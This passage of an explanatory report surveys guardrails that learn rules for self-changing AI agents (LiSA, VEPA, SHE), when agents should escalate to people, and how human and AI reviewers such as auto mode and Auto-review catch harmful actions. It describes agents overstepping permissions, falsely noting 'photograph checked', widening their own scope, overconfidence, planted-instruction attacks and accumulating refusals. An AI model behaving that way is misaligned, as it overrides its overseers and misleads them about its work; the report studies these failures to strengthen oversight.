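| Original, without learning | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| AGrail | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Broad rules only, with no threshold | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

When every report was correct, removing the threshold from LiSA lowered its score by only 0.003, while removing the local rules lowered it by 0.031. The threshold became important when a fifth of the reports were wrong. Without it, the score fell from 0.917 to 0.854.

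### VEPA writes rules that a program can check

A language model has to interpret LiSA's rules and may do so differently from one case to the next. Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, replace the written rules with formal ones that a program can execute. A language model called the parser first fills in a form about each action, covering matters such as who is acting, what data the action involves and who will receive it. Every entry must come from a fixed list. In the shop, a rule might say:

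$$\text{action} = \text{refund} \ \wedge\ \text{photo source} = \text{another customer} \ \Rightarrow\ \text{refuse}$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". After people have marked some of its decisions as right or wrong, VEPA revises its rules as follows:

1. It separates the cases that its rules decided correctly from those they got wrong or left undecided.
2. A language model proposes edits to the rules. It can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge them, and it produces up to 30 candidate sets of rules.
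3. An ordinary program, the verifier, rejects any set that contains an invalid rule or a conflict.
4. The system scores each remaining set on the mistakes it repairs and on the correct decisions it preserves. It chooses the set whose lower score is highest, so a set that scores 0.7 and 0.9 beats one that scores 0.95 and 0.6.
5. A rule in the chosen set gains authority over real decisions once it has enough evidence.

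Two rules conflict if some possible case satisfies both and they give opposite decisions. Suppose the shop already has a rule to pay every claim under $20. A $15 claim with a copied photograph would satisfy both that rule and the new one. The verifier finds this case and returns it to the language model, which can narrow the older rule to exclude copied photographs. Because the forms have a fixed set of fields and answers, the verifier can rule out conflicts for every case a form can describe. LiSA, by contrast, uses its model to determine which retrieved rules apply and whether one should override another.

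VEPA requires the median estimate of a rule's error rate to be at most 5%. A rule needs 13 supporting cases if there are no contradictions, about 32 with one and about 51 with two. This standard is lenient, because a rule that only just passes has nearly a 50% chance of a true error rate above 5%. By the same formula, 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 5% would require 58 cases without a contradiction. The count can also include the cases that the language model used to write the rule, which makes the rule look more reliable than it is. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge both limits and say they chose a lenient setting so that rules could accumulate from sparse feedback.

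Verification guarantees that the rules are valid and consistent, and that the same completed form always gets the same decision from the same rules. It doesn't guarantee that the form is correct. If the parser records a copied photograph as the customer's own, the program will still apply the wrong rule. And if the form has no field for the source of a photograph, VEPA can't express the vase rule until engineers add one.

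The researchers tested VEPA on recorded agent behaviour from three benchmarks. On a mixture of all three, its F1 score was 0.86, compared with 0.80 for LiSA and 0.78 for AGrail. This comparison used only cases covered by VEPA's active rules, which may favour it. When a language model decided the uncovered cases, the combined system still scored highest over the whole mixture. After the updates, VEPA got 3.8% of a set of previously correct decisions wrong, compared with 8.5% for LiSA. In a test that counted uncovered cases as errors, removing the verifier lowered VEPA's score by 0.13, while removing the evidence requirement lowered it by 0.03.

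### SHE tests each edit for safety and usefulness

Qu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SHE*, treat the guardrail as something to improve in rounds of testing. SHE can edit four parts of an agent's harness: its general safety instructions, a bank of specific rules, a memory of failures that earlier edits didn't fix, and a policy for using tools. In each round, it runs the agent on test tasks, and a language model diagnoses the failures and proposes a limited edit to the responsible part. The model then checks that the edit doesn't merely exploit the scoring or remove useful abilities without reason. SHE tests the edited version and keeps it only if

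$$S_{\text{new}} > S_{\text{old}} \quad\text{and}\quad U_{\text{new}} \ge U_{\text{old}},$$

where $S$ is the safety score and $U$ measures how well the agent does its ordinary work. Otherwise it restores the previous version and records why the edit failed.

SHE accepted edits in only five of 20 rounds. The researchers then tested the result on 185 tasks that SHE had not used for learning.

| | No protection | SHE before learning | SHE after learning |
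|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 34.6% | 8.6% | 5.5% |
| Unsafe behaviour without an attack | 42.9% | 25.7% | 19.8% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 38.7% | 33.5% | 47.6% |

Most of the improvement in safety came from the version the researchers designed before any learning. Learning added a smaller improvement in safety and a large one in usefulness. GPT-5.5 both wrote the edits and judged these results, so some of the gain could reflect its own standard of safety. On AgentHarm, a separate benchmark judged by GPT-4o, learning reduced the harm score from 19.8% to 9.8%.

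This acceptance rule applies the simple gate to two scores. SHE learned from only 15 tasks, each run under six conditions and repeated once, so a significance test like SAGE's would make its decisions more reliable.

### The vase report in each design

The four systems would respond differently to the copied photograph.

| System | What it might write | When the rule takes effect | What decides the next claim |
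|---|---|---|---|
| AGrail | A check that the photograph shows this customer's item | At once, if the Analyzer thinks of it | A language model, perhaps with an image-search tool |
| LiSA | "Refuse damage claims supported by someone else's photograph" | After about five reports with no contradiction | A language model that reads the rule |
| VEPA | A formal rule about refunds and the source of the photograph | After 13 cases with no contradiction | A program, once a language model has filled in the form |
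| SHE | An edit to the tool policy, requiring a photograph check before payment | After a test in which safety rises and usefulness doesn't fall | The edited tool policy |

If the fraud happens twice a month, LiSA would need more than two months to collect five reports, and VEPA would need more than six months to collect 13 cases, but staff can write a rule the same afternoon. Learning from reports therefore suits small, frequent mistakes better than rare, serious ones.

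### Rules that are too broad

A guardrail could react to the vase by refusing every claim with a photograph that also appears on the website. LiSA's threshold should delay such a rule, but its way of counting evidence weakens this protection. All the reports from one day form a single group, and every report in the group with the same correct decision counts as initial support for each new rule. If five customers report five different frauds on the same day, the photograph rule could start with five supporting reports, although only one of them involved a photograph. The shop should count only the cases a rule applies to, as VEPA does by running each rule on its stored cases.

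Missing information can also make a formal rule too broad. When VEPA's parser can't determine where a photograph came from, it enters "unknown". A rule that refuses any photograph whose source is not the claimant would refuse this claim too, unless it has an exception for unknown sources.

### Refusals that accumulate

SHE must preserve usefulness, which should stop it from becoming safer merely by refusing more, but the result depends on what the tests count as useful. In one task, a user asked an agent to download the best note-taking app to a phone. The safety target did not allow the agent to install apps for the user, so SHE learned to let the agent recommend apps but not install them. A user who wanted the app installed would find the agent less useful.

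SHE also made the agent less useful under one kind of attack. When attackers placed instructions in material that the agent retrieved, the unprotected agent completed 46.5% of its tasks. With SHE, it completed 35.7% after learning, although its average completion rate across all the attacks rose.

LiSA learns only from mistakes that somebody reports. If honest customers give up after a mistaken refusal, LiSA gets no report to learn from. To find these mistakes, the shop could have staff review a random sample of refused claims, including those that nobody complained about.

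### False and malicious reports

LiSA's results with reversed reports are encouraging, but the researchers reversed them at random. If one report in ten is wrong and errors are independent, the chance that five particular reports are all wrong is $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. Five false reports from the same group of fraudsters are not independent, but the formula gives them as much weight as five honest reports.

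In a more targeted test, Nguyen and colleagues corrupted 10% of the feedback, with all the errors in cases involving planted instructions. VEPA's score still rose from 0.68 to 0.83 during the test. It finished 0.05 ahead of LiSA and 0.08 ahead of AGrail, but only 0.02 ahead of the best of the other methods. This is better evidence than a test with random errors, but the errors still didn't come from people who were watching the guardrail and adjusting their reports.

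The shop could count at most one report per customer, and only after staff confirm it. Staff should also review LiSA's local rules, since these can take effect with very little evidence.

### Should a guardrail be free to tighten itself?

Another protection is the rule in Soni's system that a guardrail may tighten itself but only a person may loosen it. Under this rule, a false report could delay a legitimate refund but couldn't cause the guardrail to approve a fraudulent one.

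To apply this rule, the shop needs to know which changes are stricter. Let $R$ be the set of cases that the guardrail's rules refuse and $A$ the set that they allow. A change only tightens the rules if

$$R_{\text{old}} \subseteq R_{\text{new}} \quad\text{and}\quad A_{\text{new}} \subseteq A_{\text{old}}.$$

The new rules must still refuse everything the old ones refused. A program could check this for formal rules like VEPA's, but it is much harder to check for rules written in ordinary language. For example, an instruction to "ask for the original photograph" sounds stricter, but a language model might take it to mean that any claim with an original photograph deserves a refund.

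The cost is that mistaken refusals build up until a person removes them. Suppose the guardrail adds one rule a week and each rule wrongly stops 0.5% of honest requests, independently of the others. After a year, the share of honest requests stopped would be

$$1 - 0.995^{52} \approx 23\%.$$

With 980 honest requests a day, that is about 225 customers. A supervisor would have to review the rules often enough to prevent this, and many of the reviews would concern small refunds. The restriction would also block some useful learning. For example, AGrail deletes checks that interfere with legitimate work, and VEPA withdraws a rule's authority when new cases contradict it, even if the rule is a refusal.

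None of the four studies tested a guardrail under this restriction. LiSA comes closest because it has separate evidence thresholds for rules that allow and rules that refuse. A high threshold for allowing would slow the guardrail's move towards leniency but not prevent it. Kim and colleagues used the same threshold for both and don't claim to have shown that different ones would control the balance of errors. Soni's demonstration changed a single risk threshold, so it gives little evidence of how refusals would build up over a year. The case for the rule therefore rests on reasoning, not on a measured comparison of the harm it prevents and the delays it causes.

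Letting the guardrail add temporary rules would be a reasonable compromise for the shop. A new rule could hold matching claims for a supervisor and expire after two weeks unless staff approve it. When a rule expires, the guardrail returns to rules that a person has already accepted, so the agent gains no new permission.

### When the guardrail and the agent both change

*Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines co-evolution as a process in which at least two parts of a system change and keep influencing each other's changes. Researchers use it deliberately to train models that attack and defend. In the shop it could happen by accident, because the agent learns from what the guardrail lets through and the guardrail learns from the cases the agent produces.

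The agent and the guardrail could drift in the same direction. Customers who receive refunds they aren't owed have no reason to report them, while customers whose claims the shop refuses often complain. If the agent becomes too generous, most reports may still be complaints that the guardrail is too strict.

A rule can also become wrong because the agent has changed. Suppose VEPA has learned to allow refunds when the agent's notes include "photograph checked", and 200 cases support this rule. The agent then changes its routine and starts writing this without checking the photograph. The rule would keep its authority under VEPA's formula until about ten cases had contradicted it. VEPA recalculates the evidence when a rule changes, but not when the agent does. The shop should suspend any rule that relies on a part of the agent that has just changed, and collect new evidence for it.

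Old cases remain useful as tests. Zong and colleagues describe how AlphaStar, an AI system that played a strategy game, trained against past versions of its opponents so that it wouldn't forget how to beat them. Similarly, the shop could keep all confirmed fraud cases and test each new pairing of agent and guardrail on them.

None of the four studies tested its guardrail on an agent that was changing itself. VEPA's tests used recorded behaviour, so the agent couldn't respond to the guardrail's decisions. LiSA's used fixed benchmark cases. AGrail carried its memory from web tasks to medical records, with no loss of performance when it used Claude and a 5.6% drop with GPT-4o, but this tested a change of task rather than a change in the agent. Qu and colleagues kept the agent's model fixed while SHE learned, then applied the finished guardrail to three other models. It made them safer than they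 were without protection, which suggests that a learned guardrail can still work after one change of model, though an agent that changes every night would be a harder test.

*SafeEvolve* (2026) may come closer. (Mao and colleagues' skill-review method has the same name but is separate.) Its subtitle describes the "co-evolution" of the harness and the policy, meaning the agent's learned way of choosing actions. The method rejects any harness edit that worsens safety, ordinary work or the quality of execution. It tests an edit by changing one component of the harness, holding the others fixed and running both versions on the same tasks. The shop could do something similar by letting the agent change on some nights and the guardrail on others, so that when a test fails, staff know which of the two to restore.

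## When should an agent stop and ask?

Some claims are too doubtful for the refund agent or its guardrail to settle. The agent can decide anyway and risk a mistake, or refer the claim to a supervisor, whose time costs money. If it refers every claim, the shop saves no work. The best choice depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong and how much a mistake or a review would cost.

### The cost rule

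Let $e$ be the probability that the agent's decision is wrong, $L$ the loss from a wrong decision, and $c$ the cost of a review. Acting costs $eL$ on average. Asking costs $c$, assuming the reviewer always gets the answer right. The agent should therefore ask when

$$eL > c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad e > \frac{c}{L}.$$

Suppose a review costs $8, because it takes 12 minutes of a supervisor's time at $40 an hour. Suppose also that a wrong refund of $100 costs the shop $200, because staff have to investigate it and it encourages more false claims. The agent should then ask whenever its chance of error is above 8/200, or 4%. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, calculates the cost of reviews in the same way, and *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) traces this way of setting the threshold to work from 1977.

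The threshold for asking depends on how much an error would cost. If a wrong refund costs twice its amount, the agent should ask above a 20% chance of error for a $20 refund, but above 1% for a $400 refund. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds that the threshold rises if reviewers also make mistakes. For example, if 3% of reviewed decisions are still wrong, a 4% threshold rises to 7%.

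The rule works only if the agent's estimate of $e$ is right. Suppose the agent estimates its error rate at 2%, but a self-change has raised the true rate to 10%. The agent expects acting to cost $4 on average and asking to cost $8, so it acts. Acting actually costs $20 on average, so over 1,000 such requests the shop loses $12,000 more than if a supervisor had reviewed them all.

Reviewing every request would also be wasteful if the mistakes are concentrated. Suppose 82 of the 100 wrong decisions fall among 100 requests that look suspicious, and the other 18 are spread over the remaining 900. Reviewing only the suspicious requests costs $800 and leaves $3,600 in losses, for a total of $4,400, compared with $8,000 for reviewing everything and $20,000 for reviewing nothing. This requires the agent to rank requests by risk. To decide which requests are risky enough to review, the agent also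 needs calibration, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right.

### Eight models, eight thresholds

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested whether language models follow this rule. They used records of human decisions and had models predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. They used a fifth task, about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident, as a check on the others.

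Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass it to a person. Most prompts included a hint about the prediction's likely reliability, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers varied the hint to estimate the accuracy at which a model would pass half of its cases to a person. If the model follows the cost rule, that accuracy also gives the ratio of the cost it assigns to an error to the cost it assigns to a review.

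| Model | Accuracy at which it passes on half its cases | Implied cost of an error, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | No finite value |

At the shop, an error costs as much as 25 reviews, so the agent should ask whenever it is less than 96% sure. Most of these models would ask too rarely. The last two would escalate more than half their cases even if they were always right, although this estimate extends a straight line through uneven data. Neither model size nor family predicted the threshold. The models were not told any costs in this part of the experiment, so the figures show their default habits rather than a failure to follow instructions. On the self-driving task, the six models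 tested escalated at least 68% of cases, with or without a hint.

To measure calibration, the researchers removed the hint and inferred each model's confidence from how often it still asked. Confidence was too high in 201 of 304 comparisons. The models' average confidence ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average confidence of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its confidence was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. Checking only the average would miss these errors.

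The researchers then tried to correct the behaviour by telling two models that an error was four times as bad as a review, which makes 75% the right threshold. They counted how often each model made the better choice by that measure.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning before answering | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

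Training worked even better. After Qwen3.5-9B was trained on worked examples of the cost calculation, it chose correctly in 98% to 100% of cases on all four main tasks, including the film task, which was not in its training. But the examples took the accuracy figure from the hint. Without a hint, the model generated its own figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time at the four-to-one cost ratio. Training had taught it the calculation but not how to estimate its own accuracy, so a self-optimising agent trained this way would still need someone to supply a new accuracy figure after each change.

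### Models ask less when they do the work themselves

In those tests, the models judged a prediction that was already in front of them. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compared models' judgements with what they did when given the task. Ten models read short scenarios, each with a proposed action such as deleting a file, and chose whether to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. They then received 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with tools. Every model asked less often when it had to do the task. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgements but asked in only 4.2% of the tasks. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but a shop can't rely on an agent's answers about when it would ask.

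Other tests also find that agents ask too little. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), agents completed 75% to 89% of tasks when they had all the information, but 4% to 24% when they had to notice that something was missing and decide whether to ask for it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues found that some agents predicted they would succeed 77% of the time but succeeded 22% of the time.

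The wording of the question also affects whether the agent acts on the answer. In Pochampally's tests, an agent that asked a simple permission question and got the reply "yes" went ahead 97.5% of the time, compared with only a third of the time when it had asked about timing and got a plain "yes". The refund agent should therefore ask "May I refund $60 for this vase?" and ask for any more information separately.

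### A threshold that moves as the work proceeds

Under the cost rule, an agent decides once whether to ask, but it collects evidence as it works. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats asking as an optimal-stopping problem, in which the agent decides at each step whether to continue or hand over. In this design, a small model hands over to a stronger model, not a person.

The small model keeps a running estimate, $B_t$, of the probability that its final answer will be right. Each new piece of evidence changes the odds:

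$$\frac{B_{t+1}}{1-B_{t+1}} = \frac{B_t}{1-B_t} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{evidence} \mid \text{answer will be right})}{\Pr(\text{evidence} \mid \text{answer will be wrong})}$$

Suppose the refund agent starts out 90% sure that it should pay for a broken vase, which is odds of 9 to 1. It then finds that the customer has made three similar claims this year, which is four times as likely if paying would be a mistake, so the odds fall to 2.25 to 1, or 69%. Next it checks the photograph, which is new and shows the right vase. That is twenty times as likely if paying is correct, so the odds rise to 45 to 1, or 98%, and the agent can pay. If it had stopped to ask when it found the earlier claims, the shop would have spent $8 on a review it didn't need.

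Waiting therefore has a value, which Shaikh calculates by working backwards from the last step. If $\kappa$ is the cost of one more step, $\gamma$ the cost of handing over and $q$ the chance that the stronger model is right, the lowest expected cost from step $t$ onwards is

$$V_t(b) = \min\{\,\gamma + (1-q)L,\;\; \kappa + \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(B_{t+1}) \mid B_t = b]\,\}$$

where $b$ is the current estimate. The first option is to hand over now, and the second is to take another step and then choose again. At the last step there is nothing to wait for, and the model should hand over if its estimate is below $q - \gamma/L$. With a reviewer who is always right and the shop's costs, this is $1 - 8/200$, or 96%, the same as the cost rule.

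Before the last step, the threshold can be much lower. In Shaikh's simulation of 40 steps that each used few resources, it rose slowly from 2% to 8% and then jumped to 75% at the end. The small model handed over 40% of tasks, and 96.0% of the final answers were right. With a simpler rule that ignored the value of waiting, it handed over 68%, and 93.4% were right. If each step uses a lot of resources, the threshold can start high and fall. The refund agent's look-ups use almost none, so it should usually finish them and ask just before it pays.

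Shaikh also tried the approach on 257 real programming tasks, with a small model that solved 62.3% alone and a larger one that solved 80.9%. The small model handed over 37% of tasks, usually less than a third of the way through, and the pair solved 74.7% while generating about as much text as the small model alone. This test supports the running estimate but does not test the moving threshold, because it used a single fixed one. Unlike a larger model, a supervisor may also be busy or, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) assumes, become less reliable as cases pile up, but Shaikh's formula treats $\gamma$ and $q$ as constants.

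The design depends most on calibration. Shaikh proves that, at the break-even threshold, the average extra cost of using a wrong estimate is at most $L$ times the average error in that estimate. If the refund agent estimates a 98% chance of being right when the true chance is 90%, the limit is $0.08 \times \$200 = \$16$ a case, and the actual extra cost is $12.

A self-change can cause such an error without altering the formula. If the agent has started to write "photograph checked" without looking, as in the earlier example, the system still multiplies the odds by twenty. It calculates 98% for the vase instead of the correct 69%, and pays without the $8 review, at an expected cost of about $62.

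### Does self-change make agents overconfident?

Several studies suggest that training can make a model's confidence less reliable. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a common way to improve reasoning, makes models more overconfident.

The training method affects calibration. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that GRPO, which was used to train one of the tool-using models described earlier, produced overconfident predictions of uncertain outcomes, while two other methods produced well-calibrated ones. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning harmed calibration, but adding a reward for accurate confidence improved it.

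In *Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), two small models criticised and revised their own answers over several rounds. The gap between confidence and accuracy tended to grow, and by the fifth round high-confidence answers were less often right. Adjusting the confidence scores after the last round reduced the gap most, while adjusting them only before the first round could leave it wider than no adjustment. The abstract favours adjusting after every round, but the reported results do not support this. The models kept nothing for later tasks, so this is not self-change in the full sense.

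An agent's confidence estimates can also become more reliable with experience. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) describes estimates based on a store of past tasks with known results. As the store grew, the chance that a randomly chosen success on AppWorld got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure rose from 63% to 81%. In *Critic Experience Bank* (2026), a separate critic that learned from completed tasks became better calibrated than one that stayed fixed. Both systems learned from feedback about which answers or tasks had succeeded. The refund agent mostly gets ratings instead, so it would learn to be confident about whatever pleases customers.

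None of these studies measured how often an agent asked a person for help before and after a lasting self-change. The claim that self-change leads agents to ask too rarely is therefore inferred from changes in confidence, and the evidence on those changes is mixed. There is stronger evidence for the narrower claim that an old threshold may not suit a changed agent. *Continual Calibration* (2026) reports that a threshold set before fine-tuning can fail badly afterwards, and that a new one based on fresh data can work. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) also recommends recalibrating with fresh data from the updated agent.

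### Triggers that don't depend on confidence

Until the shop has that fresh data, it can use triggers for asking that don't depend on the agent's confidence. In Shaikh's simulation, when 30% of the small model's failures looked like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, yet the model handed over only 37% of tasks, down from 47%. These hidden failures would not have affected a trigger based on refund size.

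**Irreversible actions.** The agent should ask before doing anything that staff can't undo, such as permanently deleting an order record. In Pochampally's matched scenarios, models went ahead less often when the action was irreversible, but the drop ranged from 17 to 63 percentage points. Some of those scenarios also changed other details, so irreversibility may not explain the whole drop.

The $100 spending cap and the $5,000 daily limit already work this way. An alert at $3,000 would give a supervisor time to look before spending reaches the daily limit and customers have to wait.

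**Tasks outside the agent's scope.** If the shop starts selling concert tickets, the agent's record with vases is weak evidence of how well it will handle ticket refunds. A program should check the product type against a list that staff have approved, because an agent that has widened its own instructions may no longer classify tickets as outside its scope.

**A recent self-change.** After the agent makes a change that affects refund decisions, a supervisor could review the next 75. If all 75 are right, the shop can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 4%. An agent whose error rate had risen to 10% would have less than a one-in-2,000 chance of getting all 75 right. The reviews cost $600, which would be excessive after every edit, so the shop should reserve them for the changes that its plan already sends to a person.

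An agent can stop and ask when a second model, deciding the same case separately, disagrees with it. Suppose the second model is wrong 5% of the time and its mistakes are independent of the agent's. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time, the two disagree on about 68 of 1,000 requests. If a self-change raises the agent's error rate to 10%, they disagree on 140, so the number of reviews rises even if the agent's confidence doesn't change. Only about five of the agent's 100 mistakes would then escape review. But if the second model reads the same misleading notes and repeats 60 of those mistakes, all 60 escape. It should therefore see the customer's message and the order record, but not the agent's notes or conclusion. Asking the agent to check itself is a poor substitute. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found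 that models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers presented as a user's.

Repeated failure can also be a reason to stop and ask. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes a self-evolving agent that changes its approach when an action keeps failing, then pauses and asks a person for help if nothing works.

Models follow explicit triggers well. When a written policy settled whether to act or ask, the three models that Pochampally tested chose correctly 97% to 100% of the time. A program outside the agent should enforce the policy, as with the shop's other limits.

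Fixed triggers send many correct decisions to a supervisor, and they miss a doubtful $40 claim that breaks no rule. The shop can catch such a claim by also requiring a review when the agent's confidence is low, as long as high confidence never cancels a fixed trigger. An overconfident agent would then miss some useful reviews, but it couldn't skip any that a fixed trigger requires. Staff should also check a random sample of the decisions that triggered no review, because the cases that reach a supervisor are unusual and would misrepresent how well the agent's confidence matches its results.

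## Who answers an escalation, and how reliable is the answer?

A fixed trigger can send a doubtful refund to the supervisor, but it can't ensure that the supervisor reads it carefully. The cost rule for deciding when to ask assumes that the reviewer is always right, or is wrong at a known rate. In practice, reviewers approve nearly every request, and the evidence suggests they get worse as requests pile up. Some companies therefore have a second AI model check the agent's requests first and pass only those it can't settle to a person.

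### People approve almost everything

Claude Code's users accepted 93% of its permission requests when Anthropic first described auto mode, and 97% according to figures Anthropic gave in August 2026. A high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve those too. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Some of those rejections were probably matters of taste rather than dangers caught, but people do seem to read a plan more closely than another request to run a command. The refund shop could therefore show the supervisor all proposed self-changes together once a day, as a plan, separate from the refund queue.

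Anthropic tested whether reviewers pay attention by planting dangerous requests in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the answer. The dangerous commands never ran. The testers refused 143 of them, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, and Anthropic published the result while making its AI checker the default. But even if ordinary users caught three times as many, they would still miss more than half.

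Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The reasons for the interruptions only partly support this interpretation. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Danger isn't listed separately among the common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented harm.

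Other users switch the permission checks off before they begin, as happens in a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 problem reports it analysed. In 80 of those 105, actions had run with automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

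### Why do attentive people miss mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A supervisor who sees "Agent recommends: pay" beside every claim is in a similar position.

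Alert fatigue is a separate problem, in which people respond less carefully after many warnings. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two possible mechanisms. Clinicians may have too much work and too many uninformative alerts, or they may grow used to an alert they have seen many times. Fewer and clearer alerts should help an overloaded supervisor. If the supervisor has grown used to an alert, it should appear only when something is new. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe giving up on reviewing because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information, which fits the first mechanism.

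*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on reviewing an agent's work. In the study, 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes delivered code with a hidden fault. The faulty code passed the visible checks, but the instructions had warned that these covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

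Time spent on a task was a much better sign than confidence of whether a participant had fixed the fault. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of that difference is the time it takes to make a repair, so a longer review isn't necessarily a better one. Beginners fixed about 17% of the faults and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

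People were more careful after a visible failure, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came between the visible failure and the hidden fault. The samples are small, but if the pattern holds, a supervisor who has just caught a fraud will check the next claim closely and then become less careful.

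### AI reviewers decide the routine cases

Auto mode's checker is one such reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes another, used in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run local commands. When it wants to do something outside the sandbox, such as contacting a website, a separate Codex agent considers what the user intended, the security policy and the likely effects, and approves or denies the request. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, this reviewer can approve even a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough.

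In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720.

The two companies have published these error rates:

| Reviewer | Test | Harmful actions missed |
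|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 52 real cases of overstepping | 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic cases of overstepping | 9.7% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic attacks with planted instructions | 0.7% |

The tests differ too much to rank the two products, and false alarms are even harder to compare. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. Auto-review denied 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox, in a test that compared its decisions with users' own approvals. People who approve almost everything are a poor standard, so some of those denials may have been right. According to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), automated permission systems tested on the AmPermBench benchmark missed some cases when the user's request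 was deliberately ambiguous.

In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of the exact action that was denied. The reviewer still checks that retry and can deny it again. The shop should treat its supervisor's answers the same way. Approval to refund one vase shouldn't become a rule about vases unless the supervisor has approved that rule as a self-change.

A self-optimising agent can also confuse a reviewer about who authorised what. Auto mode's checker treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Anthropic found this hard to apply when one agent hands work to another, because the first agent's instruction appears in place of the user's message and every task looks authorised. The checker therefore examines the task at the handover. The refund agent's instructions present the same problem, because a sentence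 the agent wrote last night can look like staff policy today. The shop's reviewer should see who wrote each instruction and accept only those from staff as permission.

### Can the reviewer share the agent's blind spot?

Both companies use their own models to review their agents. Auto mode's checker ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described it, and Auto-review uses GPT-5.4 Thinking. Similar training, like the shared notes in the earlier example, could lead an agent and its reviewer to make the same mistake.

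Using a separate model to review the agent's actions helps in part. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent under pressure to finish a task tends to treat approval as one more obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. Anthropic also limits what its checker can read. The checker did worse on real cases of overstepping when it was given the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls. With only the agent's commands, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Neither measure helps if both models make the same factual error, such as interpreting a courier's code for "delayed" as "lost".

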